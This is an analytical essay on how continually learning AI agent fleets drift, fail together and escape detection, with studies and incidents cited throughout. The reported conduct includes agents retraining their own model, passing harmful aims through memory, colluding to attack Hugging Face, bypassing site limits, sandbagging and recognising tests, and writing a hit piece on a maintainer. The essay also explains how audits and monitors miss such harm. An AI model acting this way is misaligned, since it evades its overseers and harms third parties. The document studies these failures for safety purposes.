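Shao and colleagues also tested open models that had trained themselves on tasks they generated, which changed more than their memory. Safety declined in all of them, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. After this training, one 7-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer followed harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on fraudulent websites it had previously avoided.

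These results are the most relevant to weight-based learning, but they come from models with at most 70 billion parameters. Several were "base" models, which haven't had the usual training in good behaviour, so the results may be weak evidence of how a finished product with carefully trained habits would behave.

Shao and colleagues found that agents were often careless when making and reusing tools. Agents built on eight leading models made a tool for one task and then reused it in a riskier one, and they did something unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average. In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in popular programs and asked agents to turn these programs into tools. The most careful of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. Neither test measured a decline, because neither compared an agent with an earlier version of itself, so a new agent might do just as badly.

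The fourth route was the workflow, the sequence of steps in which a system handles a task. A program spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of a coding system built on Qwen2.5-72B. The system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the new workflow looked harmless. The model wrote three answers, and a further step combined them or chose the best.

Simple probability might explain most of this. If each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, then the chance that all three are refusals is

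$$0.363^3\approx 0.048.$$

A step that picks any real answer over a refusal would therefore lower the refusal rate to about 5%. In practice the three answers would not be fully independent, but the calculation shows how a system can become much less safe without any change to the model inside it.

In these experiments, the researchers had set the agents up to change themselves. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by Irregular, a lab that tests AI security, describes an agent that changed itself without being told to. A company might run one open model on its own servers for both an application and the coding agent that maintains it. Irregular built such a system and asked the agent to fix wrong answers in the application. The agent retrained the shared model and deployed the new version, which would also run the agent in future.

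In another experiment, the agent's retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned, which affected everything that ran on that model. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the testers had trained the model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, not to answer questions about some fictional competitors. They then complained to the agent that the application refused too many questions. The refusal was modest and the agent did roughly what the complaint called for, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would lose its caution about weapons or crime in the same way.

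Irregular also found that agents often failed to finish the update and were less likely to propose retraining when the software offered an obvious fix. Still, this is the clearest case so far of an agent turning a frozen model into a changing one. A company that had chosen not to use continual learning could still end up with it by giving a maintenance agent access to the weights, the training software and the means to release a new version.

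### Learning that made agents safer

The outcome of self-updating depends a great deal on what the agent learns from. Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, built a simulated household agent that learns to deal with hazards. If it has to put an apple on a dusty plate, for example, it should wipe the plate first rather than ignore the dust or abandon the task. After each task, a program checks the agent's actions against a list of safety rules, and the agent uses the result to improve its stored instructions for handling hazards.

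With the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, the system raised the rate of tasks completed safely by 30.3%. Some of that gain must come from parts of the system other than learning, including the rules themselves and a running record of hazards in the home. The system stored lessons about finishing tasks safely, whereas Zhao and colleagues' household agents became more dangerous after storing lessons about finishing tasks.

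The approach requires someone to list the hazards in advance. This is feasible for dusty plates and running taps, but it would be much harder for a benefits office, where the harm is an unanswered letter.

Zhao and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, letting agents remember their refusals. They added 50 harmful tasks to the harmless ones and controlled what the agents stored about them. GPT-4o's behaviour kept getting less safe when it stored examples of completing harmful tasks. Storing refusals, or a mixture of the two, removed most of this decline, but GPT-4o then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had started refusing those too.

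Han and colleagues report another partial exception, in which agents that might have copied one another's collusion were put off when early attempts failed.

Attempts to repair agents after the damage had mixed results. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The same instruction reduced harmful choices in the 40 work histories from 71.8% to 51.4%. For one of the models that had trained themselves, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Warnings worked better for programs with hidden malicious code. Telling the most careful model to check whether a program was safe raised its refusal rate from 7.3% to 69.0%.

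Deleting the memory would have fully repaired the agents that only stored text, but it would also have erased their useful lessons. None of these experiments tested what happens when a repaired agent goes back to work and starts learning again. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found very little evidence on this question. They point out that a repair is harder to prove than a fault, because one bad answer establishes a fault, but a repair has to hold wherever the lesson might come back, including in any summaries or tools the agent has made from it.

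### How much carries over to a real fleet?

The effect would probably go in the same direction in other agents that store lessons about getting work done, because it did so across different laboratories, kinds of memory and models from several companies. Its size is much less certain, because it depended heavily on the model, the test and how the researchers chose their cases.

None of the models tested is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. Stronger models might be better at telling when a lesson applies, and the good results for GPT-5 and GPT 5.6 Luna somewhat support this. But Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which started out as the safest of Zhao and colleagues' models in both web tests, had the second-largest rise in the household test.

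These studies also used simulated users or none at all. Real customers might notice a bad habit and correct it, as Cursor's users indirectly did, or reward it, as some of ChatGPT's users did when it flattered them. An experiment with invented ratings can't show which would happen more often.

The experiments were also short. Zhao and colleagues' longest run was 800 tasks, which each copy in the benefits office, at 500 cases a month, would finish in about seven weeks. A plateau over that period is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of what a copy would do after three years and several changes in the law.

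The agents revealed private details, wrote malicious programs that nobody used and started fires in simulated homes. Nobody depended on the agents, and the researchers could switch them off at any time. The experiments therefore provide evidence that experience can push copies towards harmful behaviour, which is one premise of the scenario, but they don't test the later premises. The researchers also mostly followed one agent at a time, so the refund experiment could not have predicted whether other copies of that agent would learn the same lesson.

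## Would the copies go wrong separately or together?

If one copy of a customer-service agent learns to hand out refunds too freely, one shop loses some money, but if every copy learns to do so within a few months, thousands of shops lose money at once and none of them can switch to a copy without the fault. Copies do different work, which makes them diverge, but they start from the same model and often face similar rewards, which lead them to change in similar ways. Over enough updates, a weak influence that all copies share outweighs much stronger influences that differ from copy to copy. Copies can also pass habits and aims to one another, and have done so both in and outside experiments.

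### A small push in the same direction

Let one number describe how far a copy has moved from the released model, with 0 for no change and higher numbers for worse behaviour. Each update adds a push $b$ that is the same for every copy, and a random change of typical size $s$ that differs between copies and is as likely to be good as bad. After $t$ updates, copy $i$ has reached

$$x_i(t)=bt+s\sum_{k=1}^{t}\varepsilon_{i,k},$$

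where each $\varepsilon$ is an independent random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1. The shared pushes add up, so the average copy has moved by $bt$. The random changes partly cancel out, so the spread between copies grows only as $s\sqrt{t}$. The two are equal when $t=(s/b)^2$.

Suppose that $b=0.001$ and $s=0.02$. In each update, the random change is typically 20 times as large as the shared push, so someone watching one copy would see mostly noise. After 400 updates, the average shift and the spread are both 0.4. After 10,000, the average shift is 10 and the spread is only 2, so almost every copy is worse than the released model. A benefits copy that updates every Friday would take almost eight years to reach 400 updates, while a copy that updated every five hours, as often as Cursor can release a new model, would take 12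 weeks.

If a copy does serious harm once its number passes 1, about 87% of the fleet would be doing serious harm after 2,000 updates. With the same random changes but no shared push, 13% would be, and another 13% would have improved by the same amount.

This model assumes that nothing reverses a copy's drift. Repeated safety training, for example, might undo 1% of a copy's accumulated drift at each update. The average shift would then level off at 0.1 and the spread at about 0.14, and almost no copy would ever reach 1. The plateau that Zhao and colleagues found in agents with stored lessons looks more like this version. The model also ignores feedback. A copy that gets good at a trick may get more chances to use it, so differences between copies could grow much faster than $\sqrt{t}$.

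### The same average, a much worse year

Now take a fleet of $N=100{,}000$ copies, each with a probability $p=0.001$ of going badly wrong in a given year. On average, 100 fail. The standard deviation of that number is

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With independent failures, the standard deviation is 10. With a correlation of 0.01, it is about 316.

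A correlation of 0.01 hardly matters for two copies. If one fails, the chance that the other fails too rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. It matters more across a fleet of this size, which contains about five billion pairs.

The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 316 around an average of 100 means that some years must be far worse than the rest. It doesn't tell us how bad they get:

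| How the copies fail | Average | Standard deviation | Usual year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 100 | 10 | 70 to 130 failures | Little worse than usual |
| Only through a shared fault, about once in 11 years | 100 | 316 | No failures | 1,100 failures |
| Independently, except for a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a fault in every copy | 100 | 316 | 70 to 130 failures | 100,000 failures |

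Fleets like those in the last two rows have the same average and the same correlation, but the bad year is about 90 times worse in one than in the other. If 100 copies fail, the others can take over their work, but if all of them fail, people have to do it and may no longer be able to.

These numbers are invented, and little research exists to replace them with real ones. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into 144 entries by the part of the system they study and how fast the threat develops. Only 6.3% of the entries cover slow threats at the level of groups of agents or above.

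Both models also treat the copies as if they never met. In a real fleet, one copy's failure can cause another's.

### What the copies have in common

The most obvious influence the copies share is the released model itself. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents sharing a system that ran jobs set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but together they made the system almost useless. In one run it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

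Those agents were new and had nearly the same information. Anthropic expects agents with different histories to vary more, though still less than people do. Even a small difference can help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents in groups of nine could send jobs to A or B, and a group finished all eight jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. When the agents in a group each saw a different number, one model's agents chose A almost as often as when they didn't (158 times out of 216, compared with 160), but their choices varied enough within groups that nine of the 24 groups finished every job.

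Similar incentives can push copies the same way even if they never communicate. In the benefits scenario, copies in 60 offices found the same trick because every office rewarded the same weekly figures. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for such a push when all seven models they tested became less safe after storing lessons about getting work done. Those models came from four companies, so the push doesn't require a common starting model.

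Central updates and shared memory are most likely to make copies go wrong together, because they can put the same lesson into every copy. They also make repair easier. OpenAI could undo its flattering version of GPT-4o with a single rollback, but if 300 copies had each learned to flatter in their own way, each would need a separate repair.

### Can aims spread from one copy to another?

Suppose that a copy with a harmful aim passes it on to an average of $R$ other copies before someone deletes the note that carries it or the aim fades. If $R$ is 0.5, an aim that starts in one copy reaches two copies in total, on average. If $R$ is 0.9, it reaches ten. If $R$ is above 1, the aim can keep spreading until it runs out of new copies.

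In these terms, Alex Mallen argues for Redwood Research that long-term aims involving influence have a higher $R$ than others. A benefits copy that wants good figures this week gains nothing if the copy in the next town wants the same. But a copy that takes on a long-term aim involving influence has a reason to recruit others, so such an aim could start out very rare and still become common.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that spread can build on the other ways copies go wrong. A copy might pick up a bad habit from its job, turn it into a lasting aim by reflecting on it, and then pass that aim on.

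*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one agent can pass a bad aim to another. The first agent's instructions gave it a bad aim that it couldn't act on, for example because it lacked permission to delete files. A second agent with ordinary instructions then did an unrelated task, with access to the first agent's memory. Across 20 scenarios and 11 models, the second agent carried out the aim in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated it outright, and in 18% when they described only what the first agent cared about. Weaker models could pass aims to stronger ones, and an aim could survive 100 sessions of other work. Some agents without a memory tool saved the aim in an ordinary file.

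So a copy can pass on an aim that it would need help to achieve. The experiment is weaker evidence that ambitious aims spread best. In one scenario, the first agent's aim was only to get rid of a folder it believed was dangerous, which has nothing to do with influence. It left a note because it couldn't finish the job itself. Something similar happened among the OpenAI agents that set up a secret message board in July 2026. According to Axios, the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor with more resources as its computing budget ran down.

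Habits can also spread without any copy trying to spread them. In a shared pool of lessons, the trick with the bank statements might beat out a note about long-term influence because it improves the figures. Mallen's closest real example, in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. He thinks this trait spread between instances through the internet, but it didn't depend on any plan.

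The OpenAI agents are weak evidence for Mallen's view. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson argues that ambitious agents are more likely to recruit others because they need more help. But he notes that the OpenAI agents never moved beyond the modest aim of beating their test. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that it is currently easy to prevent bad ideas from spreading between agents.

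How easily a problem spreads between copies also depends on how they learn. A copy that writes to a shared memory can leave messages for its successors. If the developer instead trains a model on users' ratings, people decide which behaviour to reinforce, and a copy has no obvious way to leave a message. Mallen accepts this, and he considers dangerous spread quite unlikely for now because current models are bad at long-term planning and at avoiding notice. He expects models to improve at both, and he thinks copies may try to spread dangerous behaviour mainly when they have a good chance of success, so past clumsy failures would offer little reassurance.

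### Personas that spread through their users

Copies can go wrong together without a shared memory if people carry messages between them. Adele Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, whose owners believed they had "awakened" an AI. The cases rose sharply in early April 2025, mostly among users of GPT-4o. The chatbots took on personas with a quasi-religious interest in spirals, and many encouraged their users to help them reach a wider audience.

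Users posted "seeds", prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that describe a particular persona so that it can continue elsewhere, even on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. Some users let the personas write nearly all their posts, including long exchanges with other personas.

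*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this indirect spread and predicts that direct spread through shared memory would be simpler and more effective. But even if a developer isolated every copy's memory, people could still copy text from one chat to another.

It is hard to say how much of this spread from one case to another. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, and some users were upset to find "their" ideas in other people's posts. That suggests the cases had a common cause in one model's tendency to produce this persona. The number of cases also fell noticeably in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days, which fits this explanation. However, Lopez gives no count of the people affected, and people who post manifestos on Reddit are not typical users.

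A commenter on the article objected to calling the personas parasites. The commenter argued that users spread the messages because they believe they are helping a conscious being, much as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. Lopez replied that a persona can still harm people who help it willingly. For a fleet, the users' motives matter mainly because they affect $R$. More people will spread a persona's messages if it persuades them that it is suffering than if it asks for help with an ordinary task.

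### Copying others who break the rules

Agents can also learn by watching what others get away with. Han and colleagues had eight agents play a game in which each decided whether to collude. In one version, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% if fewer did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each round, every agent could see what the others had done.

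If an agent thinks that collusion will succeed with probability $q$, colluding raises its expected capital when

$$1.2q+0.8(1-q)>1,$$

which means when $q$ is above one half. A single successful round can therefore change the best choice for everyone.

When success needed only two or four colluders, collusion rose over the three rounds. When it needed six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often almost to zero. Training the agents not to collude helped at first. In the four-colluder version, one method cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% and another cut it to 35.7%, but the rate then climbed again. In one game with trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

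Neither of the two simple models has such a threshold, where a small initial difference decides whether a habit dies out or takes over. But the experiment was small, and it isn't clear that the agents did anything wrong. In the game where all eight ended up colluding, they described the choice as whether to share information or keep it, so they may just have learned to cooperate.

The OpenAI incident is messier but much larger. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on their message board joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined.

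The agents that found the board were usually already looking for a way to cheat, often because OpenAI had accidentally given them an impossible task. Anderson suggests that this made them easier to persuade. The models were also running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A shared incentive brought the agents to the board, and what they read there led them to do something that few would have attempted alone.

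### One agent each, or one for everyone?

A group of copies can also do badly even when none of them has learned anything harmful. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams of agents that served one user each. The users had to share something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar.

In the budget test, between 4 and 16 researchers each had jobs to run. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. But agents built on some other models stopped or shrank other users' jobs several times per run without asking.

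Direct messages didn't always help. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes about patients, Opus 5 teams booked urgent patients successfully in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them.

Better instructions closed much of the gap between teams and single agents, and sometimes put the teams ahead. Opus 5 teams in the clinic rose from 70.5% to 95.3% after the researchers told every agent to stop offering alternatives to a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. The single agent, which didn't get these instructions, scored 84.3%.

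These agents didn't learn from one test to the next, so the tests didn't measure drift. They do show that giving everyone a separate copy causes conflicts. A single agent avoids many of these, but any fault in it would affect everyone. Giving separate agents common instructions is a compromise, but one bad rule would still reach every patient's agent.

### Does variety protect the fleet?

Divergence could be a safeguard as well as a risk, because copies that diverge enough should make different mistakes, catch one another's errors and find it harder to act together.

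The protection that divergence gives against shared failures depends on whether the copies differ only in their notes or also in their weights. Copies that learn only through notes still have identical weights, so they share any blind spot that their notes don't correct. Copies whose weights change separately can differ more deeply, but are also harder for people to inspect.

Suppose that each copy misses 10% of serious faults when it checks another's work. If two checkers make independent mistakes, both miss only 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss

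$$0.1^2+0.5\times0.1\times0.9=5.5\%.$$

The second checker still helps, but much less than its owner might expect. Copies of one model can go wrong together, so Anderson argues that an agent's monitor should always be a different model, ideally from a different family.

Models from different companies aren't fully independent either. In the Hugging Face incident, about 95% of the OpenAI agents ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents on both models took part. That could reflect their common developer, but Anderson also reports a less serious case in which the UK AI Security Institute saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinate across test runs without permission. Together with the seven models that all became less safe in the same direction, this suggests that a monitor from another family would share some of the agent's weaknesses. It doesn't show how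 often the monitor and agent would miss the same fault, which is the rate that matters for checking.

A copy that notices something the others miss helps only if the others take it into account. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one of them knew favoured the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups built on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the other models' groups had the information they needed but mostly failed to use it.

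Differences between the copies also may not stop them from acting together. The agents on the message board had many different tasks but shared the goal of fooling the same scoring system. In Anthropic's pricing games, agents competing for customers fixed prices even without a private channel, by matching one another's public prices to the penny. Copies that have learned very different jobs might still cooperate if they share one interest, such as avoiding a reset.

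Directly conflicting aims do keep at least some models from cooperating. Anthropic told each of three agents to convert the same program into a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents blocked one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. In most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. More capable copies may therefore be able to work together even when they want different things.

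## Why might nobody notice until the harm is widespread?

If someone notices while only a few copies are causing harm, the damage is limited, even if the fleet's copies tend to go wrong together. In this scenario nobody notices in time, either because nobody examines the copies that have changed or because the people who examine them see nothing wrong. Examining more copies mostly takes money, but recognising a harm that nobody thought to test for is harder. AI companies have taken months to find plain misbehaviour by their own models, in cases where continual learning seems to have played no part.

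### Safety tests expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article gives the example of a government test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Experts question the model, measure how much dangerous information it provides and report the result. That result holds for a frozen model until the next version, but it becomes less reliable over time if the model keeps learning, because any conversation might change what the model knows or is willing to say.

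Suppose that each update has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of making a particular test result wrong, and that no later update makes it right again. The chance that the result still holds after $t$ updates is $0.98^t$, which falls below one half at the 35th update. A benefits copy that updates every Friday would reach that point in eight months, while a model that updates every five hours would reach it in about a week. A test's age in months therefore means little unless one also knows how often the copy has changed.

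According to the article, continued testing may not reveal that a copy has become unsafe, because a copy that learns from everything it does will also learn from the tests. It may get better at passing them without getting any safer. A developer can partly avoid this by testing a duplicate and deleting it afterwards, so the working copy doesn't learn from the test. But this doesn't help if the copy can already tell a test from real work.

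A copy's test results stay more relevant if it learns only by taking notes, because its weights don't change. According to the January 2026 article, the leading models were still some way from learning in their weights, but its point about blame also applies to copies that take notes. When a changed copy does harm, investigators have to work out whether the original training, something the copy learned later, or both caused it.

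### What hides the harm

Each copy may misbehave so rarely that its owner never sees a pattern. According to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its outputs. Suppose a copy produces 500 outputs a month and breaks a rule in 1 of every 10,000. Its owner would see a case about once every 20 months and would probably take it for a glitch, while 100,000 such copies would together break rules 5,000 times a month.

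Harm can also improve the numbers that people watch, as it did in the benefits offices, and safety scores have the same weakness. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do well on a test that counts refusals, while failing people in a crisis who needed someone to talk to. Anthropic also warns that a model may handle a user's first message well and the fifth one badly, so tests with a single question miss problems that build up. Tests can likewise miss problems in a copy that changes over five months, because few testers can wait that long for a result.

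The evidence may also be scattered among people who can't see each other's records. A law firm has good reasons not to let a vendor read its clients' files, and it can't read a hospital's records. A family that loses its rent support sees only its own letter. Each might have a piece of the evidence and no reason to think anyone else has another. With open models, there may be no central record at all, because people can run them on their own computers without telling the developer.

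Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has seen its models do this in some situations, and thinks they may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can currently detect. Models may also understand more about how people monitor them than researchers believe. A model could even "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, so that its developer releases it or watches it less.

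A copy could learn to behave better in tests without any such plan. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article suggests that it might learn to recognize the formal wording and systematic questions that testers often use, and become more cautious whenever it sees them. The test results would then not show how the copy behaves in ordinary use.

Redwood Research warns that some bad behaviour may appear only when a model has a real opportunity, so tests could miss it even in a copy that can't tell it is being tested. An agent might consider grabbing extra computing power only when a lot of it is within reach, which is rarely the case in a test before release. During testing, the model would not yet have the aim that testers are looking for, so it would have nothing to hide.

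### How far could the harm spread before an audit caught it?

Take a fleet of 100,000 copies. In the first month one copy is harmful, and the number doubles every month. Each month the developer picks 500 copies at random and audits them. If an audit of a harmful copy recognises the harm with probability $r$, the chance that the developer has caught at least one by month $m$ is

$$P_m=1-\prod_{k=1}^{m}\left(1-\frac{r\,2^{k-1}}{100{,}000}\right)^{500}\approx 1-e^{-0.005\,r\,(2^m-1)}.$$

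The table shows when that chance first passes one half:

| Audits that recognise the harm | Month | Harmful copies by then | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8th | 128 | 0.13% |
| 30% | 9th | 256 | 0.26% |
| 1% | 14th | 8,192 | 8.2% |
| None | Never | The whole fleet by month 18 | 100% |

Random audits work surprisingly well, even though the developer examines only 0.5% of the fleet each month. An auditor who misses 70% of the harm notices the problem just one month later than a perfect auditor.

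In the formula, halving the recognition rate has the same effect as halving the sample size. Auditing 500 copies a month and recognising 1% of the harm therefore detects as much harm as auditing five copies perfectly. To match 500 perfect audits at that recognition rate, the developer would have to audit 50,000 copies a month, half the fleet.

In practice, failing to recognise harm is a more serious problem than auditing too few copies. The developer knows how many copies it audits and can pay for more. It doesn't know how often its auditors recognise harm ($r$), because finding out would require a list of the harms they missed. $r$ can even be zero. If the auditors of the benefits copies check only whether each decision followed the rules, and the rules allow asking for another bank statement, they could read every case in the country without recognising any harm.

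Some of the calculation's assumptions make auditing look more effective than it would be. The calculation counts the harm as caught as soon as one audit recognises it, but somebody still has to believe the result, and false alarms could outnumber real ones, as with SEABENCH's reasoning monitor. If audits wrongly flagged 1% of harmless copies, only about one in nine alarms in the eighth month would be real. Investigators would also have to guess that another 127 copies had the same fault.

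The harm might also spread faster. If the number of harmful copies doubled every week, and a month had four weeks, a perfect auditor would probably catch the harm at the third audit, when 256 copies were harmful, which is hardly worse than before. But an auditor who recognised 1% of the harm would probably catch it only at the fifth audit, when 65,536 copies were harmful. If a bad update went to every copy at once, sampling could not catch it before it reached them all, although the first audit of any copy could then reveal it.

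Harm that spreads gradually can become widespread before anyone notices only if nobody samples individual copies, or if the people who do can't recognise what is wrong with them. A developer that sampled copies and recognised faults reasonably well would usually find the problem while it affected a few hundred copies out of 100,000.

### A false police tip and other late discoveries

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive,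 but they didn't prohibit filling in forms.

The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to*. The police, who had not known about the tip, called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts them into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government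 agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and it has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Its explanation doesn't involve continual learning, so the incidents are not evidence that experience makes copies worse. But they are relevant to how quickly anyone would notice if it did, because Anthropic took ten weeks to notice them even though it was running the test itself, had the records, and employs people to look for this kind of problem.

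More serious cases took longer to notice. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. It found three incidents, the earliest from April.

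That search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, but it missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the missed transcripts in August, while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It might have gone unnoticed for longer if no outsider had asked for the files.

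Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. So a company that keeps its records can search nearly all of them rather than rely on a sample. But this search worked because internet access leaves traces that a simple program can find. A copy that asks poor readers for too many documents leaves no such trace, and a reviewer would have to know what to look for.

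Safeguards can fail unnoticed as well. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier. A filter that isn't running produces no alerts, so it can look like a filter that has found nothing harmful.

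### An attack by an agent that no company could see in full

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a charting tool that programmers download about 130 million times a month. AI agents had been sending in so much poor code that the project required every submission to involve a human who understood the change. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent responded by publishing an angry attack on him, as he recounts in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

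It then published a post about "Two Hours of War" against gatekeepers. Later the same day, in a third post, it admitted breaking the project's code of conduct and apologised to Shambaugh, according to the Longterm Wiki. Another software project had flagged the account by then. People noticed the behaviour within hours because the victim could read the posts and knew they were about him.

Finding out who was responsible took longer. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own devices (Willison, 2026). About a week after the attack, the agent's operator came forward but gave the public little to check. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the agent had its own accounts and switched between models from several providers. Shambaugh concluded that "No one company had the full picture"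 of what it was doing. Even a provider that carefully reviewed its own records would have seen only part of the agent's work.

The operator then deleted the machine that the agent ran on. It remains unclear whether the agent had edited its own instructions before the attack, and the deletion may have destroyed the best evidence that it had. If the agent did edit them, this would be an early case of an agent changing itself in use and then harming someone. If the operator wrote them, a person gave an agent a combative character and did not supervise it. Shambaugh, in a post copied by the Longterm Wiki, called it a first-of-its-kind case of misaligned behaviour outside a laboratory. That description might fit either version, but the case would support the scenario only if the agent had edited its own instructions.

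### Who monitors what?

AI companies' most detailed monitoring covers their own use of their models. After this summer's incidents, Anthropic built a program that checks for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Internal monitoring can still be incomplete. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

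Outside reviewers have mostly looked at agents that AI companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed those used at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It makes sense to start with these agents because they are powerful and work close to the systems that train the next models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own. But the scenario is mainly about customers' copies, which get less of this attention. Companies do monitor their customers for misuse. In a reply reprinted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, says the company has blocked possible attempts to get help with biological weapons. That kind of monitoring is meant to catch bad users, so it may miss a copy that has drifted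 if its users mean no harm.

The August report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave "low" as their best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on how it had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

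Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

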